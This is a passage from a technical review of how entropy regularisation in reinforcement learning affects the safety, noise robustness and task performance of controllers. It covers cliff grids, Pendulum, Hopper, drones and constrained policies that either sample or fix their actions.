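| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 84% |

As the temperature rises past about 1.8, the inland road becomes more probable than the clifftop road. Unlike in imitation training, entropy here changes which action is most probable, so a controller can benefit even if it always takes that action.

### A fenced cliff

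Massiani and colleagues studied this question on a small grid adapted from a textbook problem. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. The agent can move in four directions and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the target, where it stays and continues to receive the entropy bonus. In the fenced version, the agent cannot step into the cliff, so it has only three actions in the cells beside it.

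The grid is small enough that Massiani and colleagues could compute the best policies almost exactly, which they did for temperatures of 1, 4 and 8. As the temperature rose, the most probable path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. When they removed the reward altogether, an agent starting on the left tended to head for the top-left corner instead of the target. The policy can reach full entropy in that corner because moving into the outer wall leaves the agent in place but still counts as a viable action.

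In the textbook version, an agent that takes occasional random steps can also learn a path further from the edge, because some of those steps take it off the cliff. Here the fence prevents falls, so the detour must come from the missing action.

There is also a theorem about rising temperatures. Write $G$ for a policy's expected discounted reward and $S$ for its expected discounted entropy. Let $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ be the best safe policies at temperatures $\alpha<\beta$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own temperature, so

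$$G_\alpha+\alpha S_\alpha\ \ge\ G_\beta+\alpha S_\beta,\qquad G_\beta+\beta S_\beta\ \ge\ G_\alpha+\beta S_\alpha.$$

Adding these gives $(\beta-\alpha)(S_\beta-S_\alpha)\ge 0$, so total entropy never falls as the temperature rises. Massiani and colleagues define one policy as more "S-robust" than another if it has more total entropy from every starting state. They prove that entropy rises with temperature, but they have only experimental evidence that the controller then withstands more noise, and they leave a precise theory to future work.

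### A penalty instead of a fence

Most machines have no fence, and a learner doesn't know in advance which actions are viable. Massiani and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a failure penalty $p$ and let the controller maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))-p\,c_t\big)\Big].$$

The cost $c_t$ is zero for viable actions and positive at some point on any path to failure. The simplest choice is to set $c_t = 1$ on the step that enters a failure state.

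Without the entropy term, any penalty above some finite size gives the exact solution to the constrained problem. The smallest such penalty is often intractable to compute, according to a University of Cologne talk abstract about earlier work by Massiani. With the entropy term, no finite penalty gives the exact solution, because each action has a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, which is never zero.

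What Massiani and colleagues prove is an approximation, for finite sets of states and actions and physics without randomness. For any temperature and any small numbers $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, every sufficiently large penalty has two effects:

- In states from which the controller can still avoid failure, each unviable action has a probability of at most $\delta$.
- The probability of each viable action is within $\epsilon$ of its value under the best safe policy.

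If $\delta$ is small enough, the mode of the policy is safe, so a controller that always takes its most probable action never fails.

The proof also shows how the penalty and the temperature compete. An unviable action is worth at most $u_1+\alpha u_2-pu_3$, and a viable one at least $v_1$, where the constants depend on the task but not on $\alpha$ or $p$. The probability of an unviable action is therefore at most

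$$\exp\left(\frac{u_1-v_1}{\alpha}+u_2-\frac{u_3\,p}{\alpha}\right).$$

To keep this below a fixed $\delta$, the penalty must grow roughly in proportion to the temperature. If the penalty stays fixed, a high enough temperature will outweigh it.

The unfenced cliff gives an exact example. An agent that falls in stays there, with no further step costs and with full entropy, just like an agent at the target. The only difference is the penalty. In a cell with the cliff on one side and the target on another, the probability of stepping off the cliff is therefore $e^{-p/\alpha}$ times the probability of stepping to the target. For the penalties and temperatures that Massiani and colleagues used in their illustrations, this means:

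| Penalty | Falls per 100 steps to the target, α = 1 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 8 | 29 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 2 | 15 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.0004 |

Making the mode safe takes a much smaller penalty. On the cliff, the smallest sufficient penalty was roughly between 10 and 16 for temperatures up to 30. A penalty of 20 would therefore make the mode safe at a temperature of 30. But in the cell just described, an agent that sampled its actions from the policy would still fall 51 times for every 100 times it stepped to the target. The guarantee is most useful for a controller that is deterministic once deployed.

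The timing of the penalty also matters. If a machine makes a mistake that leaves it unable to avoid a crash 50 steps later, and the penalty arrives only at the crash, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the penalty to 8 per cent of its full size when valued at the time of the mistake. It has to be 13 times larger to have the same effect as an immediate penalty. But Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make a neural network's value estimates numerically unstable.

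### Pendulum and Hopper

To test whether staying away from constraints helps against disturbances, Massiani and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on two simulated machines at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, with 25 random seeds per temperature. They added no outside noise during training. In testing, they executed the mode of each policy and added a random disturbance, drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, to every action. They ran each controller for 100 episodes at each noise level and counted an episode as a success if the machine never broke its constraint.

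The first machine was a pendulum that starts upright and must not tip past 90 degrees. The reward favours a lean of 40 degrees, from which the motor is too weak to pull it back upright. Falling incurs a penalty of 90 and ends the episode. The motor's torque ranges from −2 to 2, so the largest disturbances were as strong as the motor.

| Temperature | Success at noise 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
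|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 79% | 26% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 85% | 61% |

This effect is large, and it arises because controllers trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright, which takes less torque. Under the simulator's standard physics, holding it at 20 degrees from upright takes a torque of 1.7 and leaves 0.3 in reserve, while holding it at 10 degrees takes 0.9 and leaves 1.1. The small decline at a temperature of 1.0 probably reflects a few failed training runs. At a noise level of 1.8, the standard deviation between runs was 25 percentage points at that temperature and 2 at a temperature of 0.9.

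The second machine was Hopper, the one-legged robot, which has to move forward without falling out of a healthy posture. Its actions range from −1 to 1. (The paper gives the failure penalty as 500 in the text and 300 in the list of settings.)

| Temperature | Success without noise | At noise 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 76% | 44% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 19% | 8% |
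| 0.5 | 100% | 95% | 70% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 85% | 85% | 78% | 60% |

The trend is similar, but results vary much more between runs. At a temperature of 0.8 and a noise level of 0.8, the average was 58 per cent and the standard deviation was 43 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 49 points, which occurs when every controller either always succeeds or always fails. Most controllers must therefore have been close to one extreme or the other.

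The controllers' behaviour may explain the split. As the temperature rose, the robot learned a slower gait with smaller movements. At high temperatures, some controllers learned to stand still, which still earned the reward for staying healthy. Massiani and colleagues describe this as arguably the most robust behaviour. They don't report separate success rates for controllers that hopped and controllers that stood still, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from standing still.

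The experiments support the claim that a higher temperature can make a deterministic controller more tolerant of noise, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation in terms of viable actions. No external noise was added during training, but soft actor-critic samples its actions at random while it learns, and they vary more at higher temperatures. A pendulum near its limit would sometimes fall because of these random actions and incur the penalty, which could itself teach the controller to stay away from the limit. The fenced cliff experiment rules out this effect, but the experiments on the two machines do not.

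The lowest temperature tested was 0.1, so the experiments had no controller trained without entropy for comparison. They also did not include simpler remedies, such as a stricter limit on the lean or added noise during training. The pendulum's reward pushes it straight towards its limit, which makes it an unusually favourable test for any method that pushes it away.

Raising the temperature didn't visibly make a fixed penalty less effective in these tests, possibly because failure ended the episode. The controller then receives no more entropy bonus, and Massiani and colleagues point out that this loss is an additional penalty that grows with the temperature. With continuous actions, the loss is a penalty only if the future entropy is positive. A narrow Gaussian has negative entropy, which reduces the controller's reward, so ending the episode would avoid that reduction.

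### Robustness to a changed environment

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that training with entropy raises a lower bound on a controller's worst-case return. The worst case is the lowest return an adversary could cause by changing the reward or the physics, within limits, after the controller has committed to a policy.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that the worst change to the rewards lowers the reward of each action by $\alpha\ln(\pi(a|s)/\pi_0(a|s))$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature and $\pi_0$ chooses uniformly. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the policy takes one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. The adversary lowers the reward of the common action by 0.47 but has to raise that of the rare one by 0.92, so the policy loses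 0.19 on average. A deterministic policy would lose 0.69 every time.

Brekelmans and colleagues also show that when entropy is measured relative to a uniform policy, as in this example, the policy is robust to its own training reward and a higher temperature increases robustness. Eysenbach and Levine's diagrams give the opposite impression on both points.

For changes in the physics, let $p(s'|s,a)$ be the probability of the next state during training and $\tilde p$ its changed version. Eysenbach and Levine allow any change that satisfies

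$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\iint\frac{p(s'|s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a')}\,da'\,ds'\right]\le\epsilon,$$

where the average is over episodes in the original environment. The ratio is large when the change makes a previously common outcome rare. The number $\epsilon$ acts as a budget for the whole episode, so the adversary can spend most of it in a few states. For every allowed change, the expected return is at least

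$$T\exp\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\bar r_t+H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big]-\epsilon\right),\qquad \bar r_t=\tfrac1T\log r_t+H(p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)).$$

The published theorem omits the $-\epsilon$, but the bound can fail without it. For example, in a single-step problem with a reward of 1, two equally likely actions and only one possible outcome, the return is always 1, but the formula without $-\epsilon$ gives 2. Because the budget $\epsilon$ is fixed, subtracting it lowers the guaranteed return without changing which policy has the highest bound. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) includes the term in later bounds of this kind.

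To use the theorem, a designer must train on $\bar r$ instead of the reward of interest. The reward of interest has to be positive, and the designer needs to know how random the physics is in each state, unless it is equally random everywhere. For continuous states, the theorem also excludes deterministic physics, whose entropy is minus infinity. In Eysenbach and Levine's example with Gaussian physics, the measure of change is infinite unless the new physics is noisier than the old. A steady crosswind that adds no randomness would therefore be outside the set of allowed changes.

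They also prove that, for discrete actions, the budget is at least the policy's expected entropy summed over the episode, so more entropy means a larger set of allowed changes. Their experiments fit this. A robot arm learned to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser then searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Controllers trained with and without entropy both coped with small displacements. Only the one trained with entropy still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that. In another task, the arm pushed a puck that was unexpectedly shoved partway through, and only the controller with the largest entropy weight coped with the stronger shoves.

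One navigation task included dangerous regions. The policy trained with entropy acted with little randomness while passing them and varied its path more afterwards, which often took it around an obstacle added for the test. An ordinary controller with a constant level of noise added also got around the obstacle, but only by straying into the dangerous regions.

### Why robust reward is not robust safety

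A high return in the worst case can still include many violations. Suppose each safe step earns 1 and each step with a violation earns 0.01, since the theorem requires positive rewards. A guaranteed return of 180 over 200 steps allows an average of 20 violations, twice the Constrained Decision Transformer's default threshold of 10. Guaranteeing an average of at most 10 would require a return of 190.1, and guaranteeing none would require the full 200. If the reward does not include violations at all, the theorem places no limit on them.

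Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any temperature and any amount, there is a task in which the entropy-regularised policy's average return over the worst fraction of episodes is lower than the ordinary policy's by at least that amount. They construct the task from two options with almost the same average return. For example, one option always returns 10, while the other returns −1,000 once in a hundred times and about 20.2 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. An ordinary learner always takes the safe option. At a temperature of 1, and if no entropy bonus follows the choice, an entropy-regularised policy takes the risky option almost half the time and so receives −1,000 in 0.5 per cent of episodes.

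A sufficiently large failure penalty would remove this incentive, which is why Massiani and colleagues need one in addition to entropy. They draw the same distinction between preserving the return and satisfying constraints under changed conditions.

The bound also can't become exact. Ashlag and colleagues show that no term that depends only on the policy and the original physics can always equal the loss from a worst-case change in the physics. In their proof, every action in every state earns the same reward. No change in the physics can then affect the return, so the term would have to be zero for every policy.

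Action entropy also tends to spread a controller's behaviour around a single route. On a small grid, Ashlag and colleagues found that it helped against small scattered obstacles, but that a bonus for visiting varied states worked much better against a large wall across the route. Action entropy had the same weakness when they put a wall in front of a robot arm that pushes a puck. An unfamiliar danger on the usual route is more like the wall than the scattered obstacles.

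### What the learner has to know

The theorems of Massiani and colleagues and of Eysenbach and Levine assume that the learner can evaluate the consequences of actions during training, and neither theorem covers states missing from a dataset. Massiani and colleagues' viability argument requires correct values for unviable actions, which the controller learned in the Pendulum and Hopper experiments by falling over in a simulator. Eysenbach and Levine's adversary changes the physics or the reward, but the learner evaluates its policy correctly in the original environment.

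One could try to close the gap by treating the learner's mistake as a change in reward. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest using regularisation this way when a reward estimate is uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' three-action example, the learner does not know that the third action has a cost of 10. If a unit of cost cancels a unit of reward, that action is worth −7 instead of 3. At a temperature of 1, an entropy-regularised policy then earns −4.1 on average. Ashlag and colleagues' version of the guarantee for reward changes, which uses a budget, ensures only −6.6, hardly better than the −7 from always taking the dangerous action. The guarantee is this weak because the budget has to be 8.9 to cover such a large error in a single action.

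In the cliff example, the viability argument can fail if the data contain no violations. Suppose the data come from agents that never fell, and the learner extrapolates everything correctly except the penalty, which it takes to be zero. In the cell between the cliff and the target, $e^{-p/\alpha}$ is then 1, so the agent steps off the cliff as often as it steps to the target. Further from the target, stepping off looks like the better choice because it ends the step costs sooner. Raising the temperature can't help, because the learner treats all four actions as viable when only three are.

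The argument would work again if the learner treated every unrecorded action as unavailable, because the limits of the data would then act as a constraint. A bonus for future entropy might even draw the controller towards states where the recordings cover many actions. None of these experiments tested such a design, and the restriction to recorded actions, rather than the entropy bonus, would be what kept the agent off the cliff.

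## How much task performance does entropy cost, and when does it cause failure?

A bonus for future entropy steers a controller away from states where few actions are acceptable. This helps near a cliff, but some tasks can only be completed by passing through such states. For example, a drone that is close to losing its balance may need precise rotor speeds to recover. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the bonus can make a controller avoid states it needs to reach, and that more training does not correct this.

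### A narrow way to win

In the paper's smallest example, a controller makes two choices, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other first number leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. To maximise reward alone, the controller should go to the good state and then choose a number near zero.

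Now add an entropy bonus with a temperature $\alpha$ of 1. The highest total of reward and entropy available in a state is $\alpha\ln\int e^{r(a)/\alpha}\,da$. Ignoring discounting, this gives

$$V_{\text{good}}=\ln\left(0.2\,e^{1}+1.8\,e^{-20}\right)\approx-0.61,\qquad V_{\text{bad}}=\ln\left(2\,e^{-1}\right)\approx-0.31,$$

where 0.2 and 1.8 are the widths of the winning and losing ranges. The good state offers 2 more units of reward, but keeping to a tenth of the range costs $\ln 10$, or 2.3, units of entropy. The bad state therefore comes out ahead. Zhang and colleagues include a discount factor of 0.99 and get −0.603 and −0.304.

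A policy that could take any shape would still choose the good state 43 per cent of the time. But soft actor-critic has a Gaussian policy, and in Zhang and colleagues' test its mean settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state, so a controller that executed the mean would enter the bad state every time. Zhang and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from its latest trials and limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO, which also had a Gaussian policy but no entropy bonus, learned to enter the good state.

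A Gaussian policy makes the good state look even worse, because its tails also have to stay inside the winning range. The trained policy's standard deviation in that state was only 0.027. Zhang and colleagues report values under the trained policies of −1.70 for the good state and −0.49 for the bad one. Recalculating from their reported means and standard deviations gives −1.19 and −0.31, but the bad state has the higher value either way.

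### The price of precision

The same calculation works for other tasks. Suppose the acceptable actions on one route fill a range of width $w$, while another route accepts a range of width $W$. If each route takes one step, the narrow one has the higher value only if

$$r_{\text{narrow}}-r_{\text{wide}}>\alpha\ln\frac{W}{w}.$$

In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is $2.3\alpha$, so the good state has the higher value at any temperature below about 0.87. At a temperature of 1, lowering the bad state's reward from −1 to −1.4 would also give the good state the higher value.

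Zhang and colleagues point out that, for any temperature, there is some reward for the bad state that will mislead the controller. At a temperature of 0.2, that reward has to be between 0.54 and 1. The mistake then loses at most 0.46 units, compared with 2 in the original example.

The entropy bonus lost to precise control adds up over steps and over components of the action. Suppose a drone has to keep each of its four rotor speeds within a band one tenth as wide as the full range. At a temperature of 0.2, it loses a bonus worth $0.2\times4\ln10$, or 1.84 units of reward, per step compared with a route on which any speeds will do. Over 200 steps, the loss is 368 units.

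In problems with finitely many states and actions, the loss of reward from entropy regularisation is at most proportional to the temperature. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) starts from this known result. With four actions and temperature $\alpha$, the discounted average loss per step is at most $\alpha\ln4$, or 0.14 when $\alpha=0.1$.

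They then prove that the loss shrinks much faster than this as the temperature approaches zero. For a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the average loss is 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.00005 at 0.1. A little entropy therefore barely reduces the average reward when the best action is clearly better than the others. The limit of $\alpha\ln4$ has no equivalent for continuous commands, because the range of winning commands can be arbitrarily narrow.

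Zhang and colleagues use this freedom to prove a general theorem. They take any control problem with continuous actions and insert an extra state between a chosen state and each of its successors. Some actions in the extra state lead to the original successor, and the others end the episode. By adjusting the widths of these two ranges of actions and the final reward, they can make the best entropy-regularised policy behave however they like in the chosen state without changing the best ordinary policy.

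If they do this at every state, the best entropy-regularised policy performs as badly as the worst policy for the original problem. The theorem describes the optimum of the training objective, so better exploration or more data would not help. But Zhang and colleagues design the traps to suit the temperature, and the theorem doesn't show how common such traps are in real tasks.

### A car, a drone and a four-legged robot

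Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in three simulated machines that need precise control. A car had to follow a curved track at high speed, a quadrotor had to follow a straight path, and a four-legged robot had to walk using eight joints. They trained soft actor-critic at a temperature of 0.2 and PPO without an entropy bonus, with five random seeds. PPO earned more reward than soft actor-critic on all three tasks.

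The need for precision made a large difference with the drone. Soft actor-critic learned to fly a simplified version in which it controlled only total thrust and pitch. It failed every time when it had to set all four rotor speeds, while PPO succeeded.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues trained a second value network on the same data without the entropy bonus, then compared the two networks' values in states where the machine was about to go wrong. When the car was drifting off the track, the plain values were high only for a small range of commands that braked and steered back. The entropy-adjusted values were highest for a command that took the car further off the track, because the controller's choices there were so spread out that the entropy bonus made up for the lost reward.

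PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many other ways, so changing only the entropy term is a better test. In each state, Zhang and colleagues had the learner compare the values of several actions with and without the bonus for entropy in later states. If the two sets of values disagreed too much, the learner updated the policy using the values without that bonus, but kept the entropy bonus for the current action. They tested this change on soft actor-critic and on soft Q-learning, another entropy-regularised method. The table gives rewards with standard deviations.

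| Method | Car | Drone | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Soft actor-critic with the check | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,082 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the check | −2,078 ± 266 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

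The check improved both methods on the car and the drone. If these figures also come from five seeds, the four improvements are between 1.5 and 2.7 standard errors. Together they are fairly good evidence that the bonus for later entropy was causing part of the problem, though no single improvement is overwhelming evidence.

Automatic tuning, which uses the same temperature for all states, was less reliable. It improved the car's performance but worsened the drone's, and it did not match PPO on any of the three precise tasks. This may be because an easy stretch of track and a sharp correction need different amounts of entropy. Zhang and colleagues don't propose their check as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values across all possible actions is impractical for machines with many controls.

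### Many safe actions or only a few

In Massiani and colleagues' experiments, the bonus for later entropy pulled the pendulum towards safety because the pendulum has the most safe actions when upright. The same bonus pulled the car towards failure because there were few good commands on the track and many equally poor ones off it.

Entropy is therefore likely to help if many actions are safe along the desired path and fewer are safe near the danger, as with a car in the middle of an empty avenue. It is likely to do harm if the desired path needs precision and the controller can act freely after it has failed, as with a car squeezing between two parked lorries.

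A large enough failure penalty can make failed states unattractive, as in Massiani and colleagues' theorem. But the route is still narrow, so a controller that can stop before the gap or take a detour may avoid the gap and leave the task unfinished.

Entropy can also raise reward by improving exploration. Zhang and colleagues placed a wall between an agent and its goal, with a reward of 500 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for hitting the wall. The PPO agent settled in front of the wall, and the spread of its policy shrank until it no longer tried going around. The soft actor-critic agent found a way past the wall, and also did better than PPO on Hopper and on a two-link arm that has to swing upright.

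In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) separated this benefit from the reward lost by acting at random. They trained Gaussian policies with different fixed standard deviations, then tested them all without noise. On Hopper and a two-legged walker, policies trained with larger standard deviations got 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained with a standard deviation of 0.1. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the standard deviation made little difference to the final reward.

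Drones don't always do worse with entropy either. Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025), in *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, trained a drone to hover at a fixed point by setting its four rotor speeds. They compared soft actor-critic with TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, and executed deterministic actions in both cases. Both controllers hovered successfully from starting points within the training range, which extended half a metre to each side. TD3 crashed when it started 0.8 metres to the side, while soft actor-critic recovered from 1.5 metres.

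In a larger training area, automatic temperature tuning produced higher reward than a fixed temperature, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for their drone. The type of machine is evidently a poor guide to the right setting. The two tasks and the algorithms' other settings also differed.

Performance is often best at an intermediate level of entropy. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) reports that performance on a simulated humanoid rose and then fell as the total entropy allowed over a run decreased. In a scheduling task for a chip factory, *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) found that a target of 98 per cent of the maximum entropy beat a target of 50 per cent on all three performance measures. Neither experiment had a safety constraint.

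### Exploration that ignores cost

Entropy also matters during training, because a controller that learns by trial incurs real costs when it explores, and an ordinary entropy bonus doesn't account for them. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) attribute constraint violations in methods that reuse old data to two causes: exploration that ignores cost, and biased cost estimates.

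COX-Q builds on soft actor-critic. To explore, it moves the mean of the Gaussian towards actions that might earn more reward, but leaves the spread unchanged. If the estimated future cost is below the limit, it moves towards higher reward and shortens the move to keep the estimated cost within the limit. If the estimate is already above the limit, it moves in a direction that neither raises the estimated cost nor lowers the estimated reward.

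Li, Kooij and Spaan tested this in simulated traffic, with one training run per method and scenario. The table lists the number of collisions and road departures during training, and the number of collisions in 6,000 test drives.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Collisions in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with a cost penalty | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 | 282 |
| CAL, which estimates costs cautiously | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 | 245 |
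| ORAC, optimistic exploration without a cost limit | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 | 143 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 | 132 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, and slightly fewer collisions in the tests. In this experiment, the two methods differed mainly in how they explored, so the comparison supports the claim that exploration should take cost into account.

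ORAC's unsafe events in training are weaker evidence against entropy. Soft actor-critic explores by sampling actions from its entropy-regularised policy, and it had far fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC, so most of ORAC's excess probably came from its deliberate pursuit of uncertain rewards. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training in all three scenarios, but more collisions than COX-Q in the tests.

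In navigation tasks where costs were rare, limiting exploration made little difference. Violations occurred early in training, when the learners also underestimated costs. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck in such tasks. A controller trained offline doesn't explore, so of their two explanations, only underestimation could apply to it.

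### Reward and safety at different entropy levels

To measure how much entropy reduces task performance, one would train the same constrained controller at several temperatures and report reward and constraint violations for each. Massiani and colleagues come closest to this experiment. On both of their machines, returns fell as the temperature rose, while tolerance of noise generally improved.

At each step, the pendulum's reward falls by the squared difference, in radians, between its lean and 40 degrees. Holding a lean of 20 degrees for all 200 steps gives a return of about −24, and holding 10 degrees gives about −55. Leaning at 10 degrees instead of 20 therefore keeps more torque in reserve but lowers the return by about 30.

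But this loss comes from standing more upright, whatever makes the controller do so. A designer could get the same posture, and the same return on the original scale, by setting the target angle to 10 degrees and leaving out the entropy bonus. Hopper is harder to interpret, because some controllers stopped hopping at high temperatures and others only slowed down.

Adding noise from outside can make both reward and safety worse. *SafeExplorer* (2026) retrained a controller for HalfCheetah, with a recovery policy to prevent falls, while adding Gaussian noise to every action:

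| Standard deviation of the noise | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

The smallest amount of noise made no clear difference, but at 0.10 the reward was 39 per cent lower and falls more than doubled. The experiment did not use an entropy bonus, which would have let the policy reduce its spread where precision mattered. It does show that lower reward doesn't always come with greater safety.

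Comparing published results across tasks won't show how much entropy reduces performance, because designers change the temperature from task to task. For example, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses soft actor-critic with a cost penalty as a baseline. The baseline's temperature is fixed at 0.00001 for tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal. For tasks with speed limits, the learner adjusts the temperature, starting from 0.2. Entropy has almost no influence in the goal-reaching tasks, so a difference in results between the two groups could come from the temperature or from the tasks.

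### Comparing at equal cost

A safe controller usually earns less reward than a less safe one, with or without entropy regularisation. *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tests for controllers that work from camera images, reports that tighter cost limits lowered the reward of a constrained version of PPO. If an entropy-regularised controller earns less reward and also incurs less cost, obeying the constraint may account for some of the lost reward.

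To separate the two, let $R_0(C)$ be the reward that the controller without entropy earns when its cost is $C$, and let $R_\alpha(C)$ be the same for the controller with entropy. If their actual costs are $C_0$ and $C_\alpha$, the loss of reward splits into

$$R_0(C_0)-R_\alpha(C_\alpha)=\underbrace{R_0(C_0)-R_0(C_\alpha)}_{\text{price of the lower cost}}+\underbrace{R_0(C_\alpha)-R_\alpha(C_\alpha)}_{\text{price of entropy}}.$$

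The effect of entropy on reward should be measured by comparing controllers at equal cost. Suppose a controller trained without entropy earns a reward of 86 at a cost of 20, and one trained with entropy earns 76 at a cost of 10. If the controller without entropy is retrained under a stricter cost limit and earns 80 at a cost of 10, then 6 of the 10 units of lost reward came from lowering the cost and 4 came from entropy. If the controller with entropy had earned 82 instead, it would have earned 4 less than the original controller but 2 more than the retrained one, which has the same cost.

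The Constrained Decision Transformer ablation needs this correction because its deterministic version earned slightly more reward on average but incurred a much higher constraint cost. Liu and colleagues could trace the whole reward-cost curve for each version without retraining, by testing the trained controllers with different cost targets.

*SHAPO* (2026) makes such a comparison for a different change to training. It varies how strongly the learner weighs cost, plots reward against cost for each weighting, and compares the curves with and without the change.

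The comparison has to use the costs the controllers actually incur, not just the limit they meet. *SGPC* (2026) adds the same safety method to soft actor-critic and to the deterministic TD3, and both versions generally stay below a cost limit of 25. But a controller with a cost of 5 and one with a cost of 24 both meet that limit, and the first may have given up much more reward to do so. The comparison also needs enough training runs to tell a real gap between the curves from chance.

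## Should the deployed controller sample its action or use the mean?

Most arguments for drawing actions at random assume that the controller has learned something wrong. The one exception is that even a controller that knows its task perfectly may have to randomise if the limit applies only to its average cost.

### When the best policy has to randomise

Suppose a controller chooses once between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and a risky one, with reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on expected cost is 0.5. The only deterministic policy within the limit takes the safe action and earns 0. A policy that takes each action with probability 0.5 also meets the limit, with an expected cost of 0.5, and has an expected reward of 0.5.

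The same method works with whole driving policies. Suppose a cautious policy has an average reward of 80 and an average cost of 4, a fast one has a reward of 95 and a cost of 19, and the cost threshold is 10. A car that chooses between them at random before each episode, with a 40 per cent chance of choosing the fast one, has an average cost of 10 and an average reward of 86.

This needs very little randomness. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that the best policy for its constrained problem is a random mixture of at most two deterministic policies. With $N$ constraints, a mixture of $N+1$ is enough, according to *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012). A Gaussian policy, however, varies its action at every step, and an entropy bonus does not steer it towards the right 40 per cent.

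The car in the example also exceeds its threshold in 40 per cent of episodes. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) illustrates this objection with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. Stochastic policies are easier to compute, however. Efficient algorithms can find the best one under an average limit, whereas finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The 2024 paper provides an efficient algorithm for finding nearly optimal deterministic policies. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) allows only deterministic policies despite the extra difficulty, because they are easier to explain and more reliable in uses such as aircraft operations.

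A controller that tracks its accumulated cost can often do without random mixing. If it faces the two-action choice 200 times with a total cost limit of 100, it can take the risky action 100 times and then switch to the other action. It earns a total reward of 100, as much as random mixing earns on average, and its cost never exceeds the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* includes a version of its small problem in which each move left earns 1 but causes damage only 60 per cent of the time. Under an average damage limit of 5, the best memoryless policy moves left with 89 per cent probability. A policy that counts its damage and stops at 5 has the same average return, 8.3. But its return has a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 8.8 for the memoryless policy, and its damage is always exactly 5. In principle, the Constrained Decision Transformer could use its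 remaining cost target to count damage in the same way.

### Continuous commands and hard limits

The case for randomising is weaker when the controller can choose intermediate actions. Suppose the controller instead chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, with reward $v$ and cost $v^2$, so that speeds 0 and 1 match the original two actions. A steady speed of about 0.71 has a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.5, while mixing the extremes equally has the same average cost but an average reward of only 0.5.

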